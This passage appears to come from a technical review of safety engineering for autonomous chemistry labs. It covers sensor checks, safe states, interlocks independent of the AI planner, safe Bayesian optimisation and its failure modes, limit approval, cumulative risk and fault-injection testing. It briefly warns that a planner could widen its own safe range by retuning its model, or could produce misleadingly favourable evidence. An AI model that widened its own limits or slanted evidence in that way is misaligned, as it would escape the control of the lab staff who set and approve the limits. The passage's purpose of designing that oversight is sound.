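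The sensors made more errors when the researchers tested them separately. The first image model was right in 92% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and most of its errors involved small transparent objects or an uncapped vial at the far end of a rack. The gas sensors were right in 88% to 90% of runs. Open isopropanol often gave readings below the alarm threshold of 2.5 parts per million, which the team set by averaging the readings from sealed vials. The threshold therefore helps detect leaks, but a reading below it does not show that the air is safe to breathe.

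One sensor does not always detect what another misses. Before the robot handles a rack, the second image model runs only if the first has flagged a problem. If the first misses a shard of glass, the second does not run, and the gas sensor cannot detect the shard because glass gives off no vapour. While the robot is driving, a high gas reading makes it stop, but the second image model then determines whether it can continue. The robot could therefore resume despite an invisible vapour if the floor looks clean. It would be safer to keep the robot stopped until the gas reading falls or a person has checked.

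The checks lengthened hazard-free tasks by 8%, 15% and 57%. The slowest task took about 77 seconds longer, which is a reasonable delay when a collision could end the whole workflow.

### Chemist Eye: watching the room

PREVENT monitors the robot's immediate surroundings. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the same university that monitors the whole room. Its stations combine colour and depth cameras with speakers, and separate infrared cameras monitor places that may overheat. The system checks for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and temperatures above a set threshold (55 °C in the tests).

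If someone is not wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the mobile robots, plays a spoken warning and alerts staff after ten minutes. If someone seems to have collapsed or something is too hot, it alerts staff and uses a vision-language model to decide where to send the robots so that they avoid the danger and do not block the way.

The team tested this on recordings from a laboratory with three mobile robots. They simulated fires and accidents because starting a real fire or acting out an emergency near the robots would have been unsafe. The overall scores were 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where to move the robots, but results varied widely within each.

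In simple images, the better of two small models that run without an internet connection correctly identified lab coats 97.5% of the time and possible accidents 97% of the time. In images with up to three people, some partly hidden, it still recognised 97% of those in which someone was down, but it raised a false alarm in 17% of the others. It also missed 23% of the cases in which someone had no lab coat.

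The 95% figure for moving robots comes from trials in which the model received a map and a shortlist of safe positions. The researchers made the shortlist by drawing safety perimeters around people and hazards and removing the positions inside them. Without the shortlist, the models succeeded in only two to six of every ten trials, and sometimes sent robots towards the fire. Even with it, one model succeeded in only three of ten trials in one version of the accident test and five of ten in the other. Most of the safety therefore came from the perimeters, which ordinary software can apply without a language model.

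An infrared reading reached the central computer in about 0.3 seconds, while the better of the small models took about 7 seconds to assess a person's posture in the simple images and 12 seconds in the crowded ones. That model is fast enough to call for help after a fall, but a solvent fire can spread within seconds, before a robot has time to move. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own. They recommend using the models to alert people and relying mainly on smoke detectors, fire suppression and emergency shut-offs for protection.

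### Choosing a safe state

Chemist Eye stops the mobile robots when someone isn't wearing a lab coat, which keeps the chemicals the robots carry away from that person. But if a robot was on its way to take a flask off a heater, stopping it could leave the flask to overheat. Before the run, staff therefore have to choose a safe state for the stop command to put the whole experiment in. The table gives a sensible starting point for three cases.

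| Event | Stop | Keep working | Check before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot collision | Arm movement, nearby heaters | Brakes, grip on the vial, ventilation | Nobody is trapped, nothing has spilled, and the arm's recorded position is correct |
| Overheating reaction | Reagent feed, heater | Cooling, stirring, open vent, ventilation | How much unreacted reagent is in the flask |
| Fault during work with a culture | Transfers, shaking, opening of containers | Exhaust fans, filters, closed lids | Containment held throughout, and the sample is still what the record describes |

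After a collision, the arm should normally stop where it is, because the software may no longer have the obstacle's correct position and a retreat could cause a second collision. The gripper should stay closed. Some grippers lose their hold when the power or compressed air fails, so cutting the supply could make the gripper drop an open vial of acid. If the arm has trapped a person, however, someone nearby must be able to release the brakes or move the arm by hand without waiting for the software.

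Handing control to a simpler program is sometimes better than stopping. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained 15 neural networks to move a robot arm, each on a different sample of demonstrations. When the networks' outputs differ strongly for long enough, a fixed, rule-based controller takes over and finishes the task. The team reports more successful tasks and fewer serious safety violations than with a single network. Most of these results come from simulation, but the team also demonstrated the system on a real arm. The handover should help in situations unfamiliar to the networks. It would help less if the recorded position of the vial was wrong, because the rule-based controller needs that position too.

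Cutting all the power when a reaction overheats can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Suppose a mixture at 70 °C produces enough heat to warm itself by 3 °C per minute, and the cooling removes heat at the same rate. Cutting the power turns off the heater, which was adding no heat, but it also stops the cooling pump. The mixture passes 80 °C in just over three minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms.

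Stirring carries heat to the cooled walls and mixes in each new portion of reagent. If the stirrer stops while the pump keeps running, the reagent can collect in a layer. Restarting the stirrer then mixes it in all at once and may set off a violent reaction. The feed should therefore stop as soon as the stirrer does, and the stirrer should not restart automatically after a long interruption.

For a dangerous culture, containment matters more than saving the sample. A power cut stops the fans, which ends the protective inward airflow. Losing only the exhaust fan can be even worse, because a supply fan that keeps running may push contaminated air out of the room, so the supply fan should stop whenever the exhaust fails. The lids should stay closed, and staff should treat any waste from an interrupted heat treatment as live. The culture will keep growing if the incubator stays on, so the safe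 state also needs a time limit, after which someone must chill or destroy the culture.

When several experiments share a room, the safe state for one can endanger another. Firefighters may want the ventilation off to slow a fire, while a nearby culture depends on it. Staff need to settle these conflicts beforehand, because neither a planner nor a frightened technician is likely to settle them well in a few seconds.

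### Protection that works without the planner

An emergency stop can't depend on the planner, which may have caused the emergency, crashed, or lost its network connection. The planner may also be too slow. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which makes materials using a burst of electric current that can heat them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. No language model or person can respond that quickly, so the protection has to be built into the equipment.

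*Automated Shut-down Systems*, a chapter of the *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants*, explains that these systems typically act after something has gone wrong but before any material escapes. It recommends asking how the shut-down system itself could fail and how reliable its parts are. For example, if a heater cut-out uses the same thermometer as the planner, one false reading can cause both to fail.

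The settings should also leave a gap between one layer of protection and the next. For example, the planner may request up to 70 °C, the monitor intervenes at 78 °C, and the cut-out disconnects the heater at 85 °C. This works only if the flask and its contents are still safe slightly above 85 °C, since heat left in the block can keep warming them after the heater is disconnected. If 85 °C is already dangerous, all three settings have to be lower.

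A heater cut-out cannot stop a reaction that is producing its own heat, so a closed vessel also needs a relief device. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a rupture disc is a thin sheet that bursts at a set pressure. Both work without electricity or software. They have to be large enough for the fastest credible release and discharge somewhere safe. A disc that bursts into the robot's enclosure would protect the vessel but could fill the enclosure with flammable vapour.

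Power failures need the same kind of planning. Springs can close the reagent valve and open the cooling-water valve when the power fails, so both move to the safer position without a command. Mains water may keep flowing after an electric pump stops. A battery can keep a stirrer or an exhaust fan running for a limited time, which someone should compare with how long the experiment takes to become safe.

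An emergency stop button should connect directly to the equipment instead of sending a message to the planner. It should stop movement, heating and feeds, but leave cooling, stirring and containment running on a separate supply. The simplest wiring, which cuts power to everything, is usually wrong for a laboratory with reactions or cultures. The laboratory should also have a clearly labelled main switch for electrical emergencies, such as someone receiving a shock, when cutting all the power is worth the other risks.

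The planner can be allowed to trigger a stop, but it should not be able to disable or reset an interlock. Releasing the emergency stop button should not restart anything by itself. A person should inspect the equipment and reset it on the spot. *La Agente Óptima* helps by showing the people in the room the same view of the robot that the remote AI agent has, on a screen that cannot issue commands. If the screen shows an empty gripper but the person can see a vial in it, the robot should stay stopped until someone corrects the record.

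## Updating limits and controlling risk in long campaigns

Staff base the limits for a campaign on what they know when they approve the limit sheet. Over days or weeks, results may show that a limit is stricter than necessary or not strict enough. Meanwhile, the laboratory performs thousands more actions, so a failure that is too rare to matter in one run becomes likely to happen at least once. Staff are tempted to relax the limits after good results, even though they need to take more care as the number of actions grows.

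### How safe Bayesian optimisation works

Many planners use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few experiments. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested setting, the model gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which is smaller near past experiments. The planner picks a promising or informative setting, runs the experiment and updates the model.

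Basic Bayesian optimisation does not stop the planner from trying a dangerous setting. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adding limits. Constrained Bayesian optimisation looks for a final answer that respects the limits but may break them during the search. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every experiment to respect them with high probability. The constrained version is fine for a limit on purity, where a bad batch only wastes material, but a limit on pressure needs the safe version.

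Many safe methods build on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced. It begins with a "seed" set containing at least one setting that people already know is safe. It then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate a cautious bound on the result at each setting in the safe set.
2. Add nearby settings that must also be safe, given the fastest rate at which the result can change between settings.
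3. Within the safe set, identify the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow.
4. Test the most uncertain of these and update the model.

In the original paper, results have to stay above a threshold. For a temperature that has to stay at or below 80 °C, the rule for adding a setting becomes:

u(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ 80 °C

Here u(x) is the upper bound on the peak temperature at a safe setting x, d is the distance from x to the new setting x′, and L is the maximum rate at which the peak temperature can change with the setting. Suppose the upper bound is 70 °C at a feed rate of 0.8 mL per minute, and each extra mL per minute can raise the peak by at most 40 °C. A feed rate of 1.0 mL per minute could then reach 78 °C, so the algorithm may try it. A feed rate of 1.1 mL per minute could reach 82 °C, so the algorithm can't try it without more evidence.

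Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, all experiments in the campaign are safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The algorithm also gets close to the best setting it can reach safely from the seed, but it may miss a better one on the far side of a dangerous region. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to controlling heat-driven pressure waves, also describes this problem. The original version handled one safety limit, and *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* extended it to several for tuning robots.

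### One decision at an 80 °C limit

A simpler rule leaves out L and allows an experiment if the predicted temperature plus two standard deviations is within the limit. The illustrative table applies this rule to the same proposed feed rate before and after tests at nearby rates.

| | Predicted peak | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two deviations | Chance of exceeding 80 °C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
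| Before nearby tests | 72 °C | 5 °C | 82 °C | 5.5% | Refuse |
| After nearby tests | 73 °C | 2 °C | 77 °C | 0.02% | Allow |

The tests raised the predicted temperature by a degree, but they also made the prediction precise enough for the experiment to pass. The 80 °C limit stayed the same, and only the range of permitted feed rates grew. The limit is based on other factors, such as the temperature at which the mixture decomposes, so no number of successful runs at 77 °C would justify raising it to 85 °C.

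The decision depends on several assumptions. The campaign must have started from a setting known to be safe from evidence other than the model. The peak temperature must change smoothly with the feed rate, the model must describe that smoothness and the measurement noise correctly, and the thermometer must be accurate. For the percentages to be correct, the prediction errors must also follow a bell curve. Finally, each experiment must start from the same conditions, because Sui and colleagues consider only problems in which one decision does not change the situation for the next. That means a clean flask, equivalent materials and the same starting temperature every time.

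The two-deviation rule also applies to one experiment at a time. *BOATS* interprets it as roughly 95% safety per round. For an upper limit and a bell curve, the figure is closer to 97.7%. Even then, 50 independent experiments that only just meet the rule would have a 68% chance of exceeding the limit at least once. SafeOpt's theorem covers all the rounds together, but only if its bounds are calculated for that purpose.

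### How a wrong model or sensor defeats the guarantee

Calculating those bounds requires a number that describes how complicated the unknown function is, and in practice people rarely know it. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of used a shortcut instead, such as setting the bounds at a fixed two, three or four standard deviations, which voids the guarantee.

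They tested the two-deviation version on 100 synthetic functions, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the true function went outside the predicted range in about 27% of the data sets, although the rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 of the runs included at least one unsafe setting. In the first test, the model had the correct smoothness setting, an advantage that a real laboratory would not have. The failure rate for a chemical reaction could be much higher or lower, because it depends on the function and the limit.

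Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative whose safety depends on L instead. L is easier to discuss with a chemist because it has a physical meaning. It is the most the flask's temperature can rise per unit increase in feed rate. But a laboratory cannot simply measure L as it goes, because the experiments for measuring it would already have to be safe. A smooth trend is also most likely to break in a runaway reaction. If a reaction can barely keep up with the feed, a slightly faster feed might raise the peak temperature by 50 °C when the previous increase raised it by 2 °C.

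Successful runs also provide little evidence about equipment failures. A model trained on 100 runs with working cooling cannot predict how hot the flask would get if the cooling failed, so the gate still needs the separate cooling-failure calculation described earlier.

Updating the model can weaken a limit. In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), a study of controllers for a machine drive, SafeOpt broke the limits five times when the software retuned the model's settings during the search. With fixed settings it never broke them, but it took longer to find good controllers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also notes safety violations that researchers traced to incorrect model settings. A planner that can retune the model used to determine what is safe can widen its own range without anyone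 editing the limit sheet. Those settings therefore need the same protection as the limits.

A biased sensor is harder to detect, because more data make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the thermometer in the illustration reads 5 °C too low. The corrected prediction is 78 °C, and adding two standard deviations gives 82 °C, so the gate should have refused the experiment. Repeating the tests would reduce the standard deviation but not the bias. Chawla and colleagues note that dosing errors, differences in stirring and sensor drift still get into the records of automated experiments. Staff should therefore check the thermometer against an independently calibrated one before using its readings to widen a range.

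### Results from reactors and real equipment

Several chemical tests of these methods use simulated reactors. *ECCBO* (2024) describes earlier results on the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard test problem in process engineering. Constrained Bayesian optimisation often chose settings far beyond the safe limits, and the reactor stayed there until the next update. Safe Bayesian optimisation avoided those settings but needed a separate, carefully calibrated model for each limit.

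*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) simulated 50 rounds of adjusting a reactor's acidity and its temperature, which could range from 140 to 200 °C. SafeOpt met its target for violations only when the measurements were noisy enough, probably because noise kept its predicted ranges wide. A method that adjusts its safety margin as results arrive met the target at every noise level tested. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (2025), Lee and Chanona compared several safe methods on the Williams–Otto reactor. They consider the effectiveness of such methods in process engineering still poorly understood.

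Results from real equipment are encouraging but come from problems where a violation is usually tolerable. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports experiments on two accelerators, HIPA and SwissFEL. The safe versions of Bayesian optimization were much less likely to break a limit than ordinary search methods, and so avoided interrupting the beam. Some versions also restricted how far a setting could move in one step, which helped because the machine's feedback systems could not always keep up with large jumps. Heating a flask poses a similar problem because its temperature takes time to settle.

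Stricker and colleagues cite a study by Garces and colleagues in which safe Bayesian optimisation cut violations by about 80% when tuning an isotope-separation process. With that reduction, a laboratory that would have broken a limit 50 times would still break it about ten times. That would be a great improvement for a limit on product quality, but unacceptable for one that prevents a vessel from bursting.

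*Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis* (2026) describes a system that uses safe Bayesian optimisation to make diazo compounds, which are useful but unstable. The planner varied temperature, pressure, acid concentration and the time the mixture spent in a very small reactor, while a monitor kept temperature and pressure within limits that people had set beforehand. For hazardous chemistry, this is currently better than letting the planner set its own limits. The evidence supports using safe Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments within approved limits, but is too thin to justify using it to set those limits.

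### Who may change a limit

SafeOpt enlarges the set of settings it treats as safe after each result, without human approval. A laboratory can keep this automatic expansion but have people approve an outer range. For example, if they approve feed rates from 0.5 to 1.0 mL per minute, the software starts at 0.5 and increases the rate as the results allow. A rate of 1.1 needs a new approval, even if the model predicts with high confidence that it is safe.

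A program separate from the planner should decide whether to move upwards, using readings taken directly from the instruments. The planner can still ask people to widen the outer range. The table lists suggestions for who should decide and what evidence they should use.

| Change | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move within the approved range | A fixed program outside the planner | The adverse end of the prediction is within every limit, and the sensors have passed a recent check |
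| Widen the range of a setting | A named chemist who does not depend on the result | Repeated runs at the present edge, a cooling-failure calculation at the new edge, and an independent sensor check |
| Raise a limit on temperature or pressure | The chemical safety officer | New measurements of the hazard itself, such as a decomposition test |
| Tighten a limit for new runs | Anyone in the laboratory, or the monitor | A reasonable concern |

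The approver should choose some of the tests, because a planner can produce misleadingly favourable evidence even when it is not designed to deceive. For example, if it stops repeating a measurement as soon as the upper bound drops below the limit, lucky readings will count for more than they should. The approver should also see every aborted run. Twenty uneventful runs are weak evidence about rare failures. If one run in 1,000 would cause harm, there is a 98% chance of seeing no harmful runs in 20.

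Software from Stricker and colleagues lets an expert choose among candidate experiments, showing the predicted performance, the uncertainty and the probability of meeting the constraints on separate scales. In a simulated cell culture with eight settings, it beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the expert had perfect knowledge, which real experts do not have. The constraints concerned product quality, but if they covered safety, the same display would let the expert see a poor safety margin even when the predicted yield was high.

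In the staged tests of catalyst K-7 described earlier, the chemist might move from room temperature to 40 °C only if the mixture gives off no gas and, in a calorimeter, no more heat than it does without K-7. Before going from 10 mg at 40 °C to 50 mg at 58 °C, the chemist might require three such results from two batches of catalyst. It would be better to raise the temperature and the amount in separate steps, because an unexpected result would be harder to explain if both changed at once.

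Limits should tighten automatically when the evidence behind them weakens. Suppose the model predicts 73 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the flask reaches 79 °C. This is below the limit, but it is three standard deviations above the prediction, so the model is probably wrong. The software should then return new runs to the last range that does not depend on that model. It should do the same after a disagreement between two thermometers, a new batch of reagent, an overdue calibration or a tripped interlock. It should not automatically cool a reaction already running, since a lower temperature can let unreacted reagent build up.

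The laboratory should keep every version of the limit sheet, with the evidence for it and a record of who approved it, so that changes can be reversed. Restoring an old version can put experiments that are already running outside their limits. For example, if the acetic acid cap goes from 3.5 back to 3.0 mL while a flask holds 3.4 mL, that flask is immediately over the cap. A crude gate might then block every command for the flask, including the one that turns on the cooling. Whoever reverses a change therefore has to specify whether work in progress should finish under the newer limits or go to its safe state.

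### How small risks add up

If each step has the same independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in n steps is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses illustrative risks. The last row has the same number of steps as AutoDNA's longest run.

| Steps | 1 in 10,000 per step | 2 in a million per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
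| 5,000 | 39% | 1.0% |
| 11,382 | 68% | 2.3% |

A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm at each step gives a 39% chance of harm over 5,000 steps. Keeping the total below 1% requires a chance of about 2 in a million per step. No laboratory could confirm such a low rate just by watching for accidents, because it would expect only one accident in 500,000 steps, or about 44 runs as long as AutoDNA's. The laboratory has to rely on the design instead, for example by removing hazardous steps, reducing quantities or adding interlocks.

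The steps in a real campaign vary in danger. Suppose 4,900 steps move sealed tubes of salt water, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of harm, and 100 steps heat a flammable liquid, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Heating accounts for almost all of the campaign's 1% total risk, so halving the number of heating steps would reduce that risk far more than making every tube movement perfectly safe.

The total risk of a campaign can depend heavily on how failures at different steps are related. If 5,000 steps have an average chance of harm of 1 in 10,000 each, the chance of at least one harmful step could be anywhere from 0.01% to 50%. It is lowest when the failures all happen together. For example, a mislabelled bottle might be present in only one campaign in 10,000 but make every step in that campaign harmful. The total is highest when no campaign has more than one failure, so that each step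 adds its full risk. Because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, a chance of 2 in a million per step keeps it to at most 1% over 5,000 steps, even if the steps are related.

That calculation only works if each step's risk includes the effects of the steps before it. Suppose a new seal has a 1 in a million chance of failing in its first cycle, and the chance doubles every 500 cycles. Assuming a constant rate would give a 0.5% chance of failure over 5,000 cycles, but the true figure would be about 52%. Replacing the seal after 2,500 cycles would reduce that to about 4%.

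A laboratory can also give each campaign a risk budget, subtract the estimated risk of every step and stop when the budget runs out. *VABO* (2021) applies a similar idea to violations of operating limits. It keeps the total penalty for violations within a set budget, on the grounds that many industrial systems can tolerate small, brief violations in exchange for faster optimisation. This makes sense for pump wear or an off-specification product, but not for the release of a pathogen, where the laboratory should not budget for any violations.

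### Permitted steps that combine badly

SafeOpt assumes that each experiment leaves the next one unaffected, but this often fails in a laboratory because materials stay behind. In the illustrative ethyl acetate campaign, each run may use up to 8.0 mL of flammable liquid, and the enclosure may hold at most 100 mL. A gate that checked only the flask would approve all 20 runs, but if the waste bottle is inside the enclosure, 12 full-size runs would leave 96 mL there and the next would bring the total to 104 mL.

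Residue in tubes and pumps can mix materials that no single step combines. A pump might rinse a line with nitric acid and later send ethanol through it, and the two can react violently. Both uses could be on the approved list. The gate needs to track what the line contains and require a confirmed water rinse between the acid and the ethanol.

Stored materials can also become more dangerous over time. Diethyl ether slowly forms explosive peroxides after someone opens the bottle, and evaporating the ether concentrates them. A bottle that passed a peroxide test at the start of a campaign may fail one a few months later, even though its label and volume still match the record. The record therefore also needs the date of opening, the date of the last peroxide test and a date after which the gate blocks the bottle's use.

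Small errors in the inventory add up too. Suppose a pump delivers 3% more than the software requests. One addition of 2.5 mL is wrong by less than 0.1 mL, which may be within tolerance. After 200 additions, the record shows 500 mL in the waste bottle, but the bottle contains 515 mL. If its capacity is 510 mL, it overflows during the last additions.

To catch these problems, software should keep running totals for each container, each enclosure and the whole campaign, covering all users and including rinses and waste. Before a run starts, the gate should reserve the largest amounts the run could need and check that there is room for the waste, because refusing a run is much easier than dealing with a full waste bottle halfway through a reaction.

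### Comparing the record with the laboratory

*Safe-SDL* uses the term "state drift" for changes between when software issues a command and when the equipment completes it. In a long campaign, the record can also drift from the laboratory's actual state over many commands. Reconciliation means taking new measurements and correcting the record. Staff or robots might weigh the bottles, scan their barcodes and photograph the racks every few hours and whenever a person has moved something.

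When a measurement disagrees with the inventory record, someone needs to find the cause as well as correct the record. Suppose the record shows 120 mL in an ethanol bottle, but its weight corresponds to 95 mL. Changing the record to 95 mL would still leave 25 mL unaccounted for. If all of that had evaporated into the enclosure, it would have produced about 10 litres of vapour, enough to make roughly 300 litres of air flammable. Until someone finds the cause, the gate should use the more cautious figure for each check, which is 95 mL when checking whether there is enough ethanol for a run and 120 mL when checking the fire load.

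An accurate record is useful only if the system controlling the robot acts on it. *Labference* tests this in simulation. In its first experiments, an unlabelled sample sits on a balance, and the robot must add one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 g) to reach a target. For example, if the balance reads 150 g and the target is 160 g, the robot should add 10 g. The test records the choice of weight separately from whether the robot completes the task. A task is complete only when the right weight is on the pan, the robot has let go and the reading has been stable for three seconds.

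| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Both had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. Picking a weight at random would be right 25% of the time, so there is no sign that either model used the reading to choose. In one case the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g. π0.5 successfully moved the 100 g weight onto the pan, and GR00T-N1.5 moved the 50 g weight. A robot that handled reagents this way could add ten times the right amount without dropping anything, and a log that recorded only successful movements would look normal.

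The GPT-driven system always chose correctly, but it failed to complete two of its ten trials. The report links the failures to poor grips that let the weight slip. The system also needed about 30 minutes of computing per trial for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the model computed, but a real reaction would continue, so the reading could be out of date before the robot moved.

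These results cover one easy task, with few trials and different test conditions for the GPT-driven system, but they show that a robot can move skilfully and still choose wrongly. The benchmark also includes tasks with centrifuges and racks, but has no reported results for them yet. In one, a robot places a tube in a rack, the rack moves while the cameras are covered, and the robot has to retrieve the same tube from among identical ones. A laboratory should handle this by recording the tube's slot in the rack separately from the rack's position in the room, and by checking the tube's barcode before using it.

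### Restarts and expired approvals

The software's saved record is least reliable at a restart, because equipment may have kept running while the software was off. Suppose the software crashes at 02:00, 40 minutes into a heating step with a limit of 240 minutes. The heater's own controller holds the flask at 55 °C until the software restarts at 08:00. The saved record still shows 40 minutes, but the flask has been hot for 400. If the software resumed from that record, it would heat the flask for another 200 minutes.

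A safer restart follows a fixed order:

1. Put the equipment in the safe state chosen for that experiment, and block new commands from the planner.
2. Mark every unfinished action as "outcome unknown", since the equipment may have completed all, part or none of it.
3. Measure temperatures, volumes and positions again, and read the instruments' own logs.
4. Calculate what could have happened during the gap, including further reaction, evaporation or growth of a culture.
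5. Restore the running totals and fault counts, and add anything that happened during the gap.
6. Check that the approval is still valid, then ask a person before resuming any hazardous work.

The old command queue should not restart automatically. Its commands passed their checks under conditions that may no longer hold, and some may have already run.

Approvals should expire after a set date, number of runs or total quantity, whichever comes first. They should also lapse after a change to anything they were based on, such as the catalyst batch, the pump or the planner's language model. A supplier can update a model without changing its name, so the software should record the exact version and pause the campaign if the version changes.

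The expiry of an approval must not interrupt a reaction at a dangerous point. If an approval ends at 17:00 on Friday, the gate should block a four-hour run from starting at 14:00 that day. If a delay carries an approved run past the deadline, the laboratory should block new experiments but continue the cooling, stirring and containment that the current one needs. Before renewing the approval, the reviewer should compare the predicted temperatures with the measured ones, check the running totals against what is in the bottles and investigate every unexplained stop.

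## Testing the gates and approving unattended operation

Before a campaign runs unattended, staff need evidence that its safeguards work. They can gather it in stages, starting with tests that cannot hurt anyone and adding real equipment and materials only after the safeguards pass.

### Six stages of testing

| Stage | What staff do | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | Send good and bad commands to the gate with no equipment connected | Hazards for which nobody wrote a rule |
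| Replay | Run the commands and readings of past campaigns through the gate | What would have happened after a different decision |
| Simulation | Let the planner and the gate control a simulated laboratory | Anything the simulation omits or gets wrong |
| Real controllers, simulated equipment | Connect the actual control computers to a simulation | Leaks, worn parts and real sensors |
| Harmless physical trials | Run the real equipment with water, dye or empty vials | Reaction heat, toxic vapour, growing cultures |
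| Limited operation | Run the real experiment at small scale with a person present | Rare failures, slow drift and larger quantities |

Tests of the gate's rules should cover both sides of each limit. In the ethyl acetate campaign, the gate should accept a heater setting of 58 °C and refuse both 59 °C and "58" with no unit. These tests are easy to pass because the people who write them usually know the rules. When Wattoo and colleagues deliberately broke each of RABIT's rules, RABIT detected every violation. When a colleague later changed the scripts freely, RABIT initially detected only half of the errors. Someone who did not write the rules should therefore write some of the tests.

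Replaying a laboratory's past commands through the gate is an easy way to find false blocks, since nearly all of those commands were safe. But if the gate would have refused the third command of an old run, the run would have gone differently from that point, so the later recorded readings no longer apply. Past runs also contain few hazards, so a clean replay is poor evidence that the gate would catch one.

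Simulation lets the planner react to the gate's decisions. *PRISM* (2026) uses it to refine laboratory protocols, detecting collisions, missing plates and positions beyond a robot's reach. After an unintended collision, it reports the objects involved and ends the run. These checks cover only handling and would not catch a chemical hazard. Yang and colleagues ran LabGuard's rules only in a virtual laboratory, and they say physical use would need further tests with real robot movement, sensor noise and calibration errors.

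The simulator can also fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) looks for robot tests in which the simulator mishandled contact between objects and spoiled the result. Its figures imply that this happened in about 5% of the 4,800 runs in one benchmark. Staff should therefore check a sample of simulated runs, including successful ones, before relying on the totals.

The fourth stage, often called hardware-in-the-loop testing, finds timing problems that a pure simulation can hide. *FaultGene* (2026) describes such a set-up for self-driving cars. The set-up delays the timestamps on sensor data, shifts the recorded positions of sensors and flips single bits in the processors. A laboratory could connect its real heater controller to a simulated flask and delay the temperature readings by 30 seconds. The flask's behaviour would still be only as realistic as the model used to simulate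 it.

The simulator is still useful alongside physical trials. RABIT's testbed could show a vial striking the platform or two arms colliding, which the simulator could not represent, but the simulator caught the silently skipped move that RABIT had missed on the testbed. For the ethyl acetate campaign, a trial with water would show whether the pump delivers 2.5 mL and whether the heater stops at its limit, but not how the reaction behaves.

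Limited operation might then use half the approved quantities, with a chemist in the room. Staff should log everything the chemist does, because if someone straightens a crooked rack and nobody records it, the run will look like evidence that the robot can work alone.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case in a model of the software, whereas tests check only examples. One common form, model checking, explores every sequence of events that the model allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For example, the rule might be that the heater never runs without cooling water. If the software checks the flow only once, before heating, the model checker will find the sequence in which the water stops after the heater starts. The programmer can use this counterexample to fix the software.

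Once no such sequence remains, the proof covers every case in the model, which no number of tests could do. But it relies on the flow sensor being accurate, the heater switching off when commanded, the model matching the real program and the rule being the right one. For example, a proof that the heater always switches off at 60 °C offers little protection if the mixture boils at 55 °C.

*Safe-SDL* recommends verifying small, critical components, such as the gate's decision logic and the emergency shut-down sequence. It acknowledges that in existing systems the verified parts are typically a small fraction of the code, while sensor drivers and communications rely on ordinary testing. The main obstacle is the number of possible states, which doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give more than a billion states. Temperatures vary continuously, so they have to be simplified in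 the model, which could hide a problem.

Because nobody can yet verify a large language model this way, the practical alternative is to verify the gate that limits what the model can do.

### Injecting faults and measuring the response

Most normal runs never test the safeguards because nothing goes wrong. Fault injection solves this by deliberately introducing a known error under controlled conditions. For the ethyl acetate campaign, with water in place of the reagents, staff could:

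- freeze the temperature reading at its last value, and check that the heater switches off within five seconds
- put a bottle labelled K-7 in the place of R-1, and check that the gate refuses it
- block the pump's outlet while the pump still reports success, and check that the balance reveals the missing liquid
- discard the pump's reply, and check that the software does not send the same dose again
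- crash the planner during heating, and check that the monitor and the cooling keep working.

False reports of success deserve particular attention because software often accepts a device's report without checking the result. *BT-Agent* (2026), which tests robot agents, includes such reports among its faults. It also runs the same tasks with and without faults, so that failures caused by a task's difficulty are not attributed to the fault.

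Zhang and colleagues propose a standard set of such tests called L3-Bench, short for Level-3 Laboratory Benchmark. It covers diluting samples, adjusting a titration in response to measurements, and recovering from faults. The faults include displaced labware, a slipping grip, a cap that is unusually hard to turn and lost communications. Zhang and colleagues separate safety performance into four measures:

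- The violation rate is the share of operations in which the laboratory breaks at least one limit.
- The interception rate is the share of hazardous actions that the safeguards stop.
- The false-block rate is the share of normal actions that they wrongly stop.
- The time to a safe state runs from the failure until the equipment is safe.

Suppose staff run 200 operations and inject a hazardous fault into 40 of them. The safeguards stop 36 of the 40, an interception rate of 90%, and wrongly block 8 of the 160 normal operations, a false-block rate of 5%. The flask passes its temperature limit in three of the four missed cases and in two of the cases where the safeguards act too late, so the violation rate is 5 in 200, or 2.5%.

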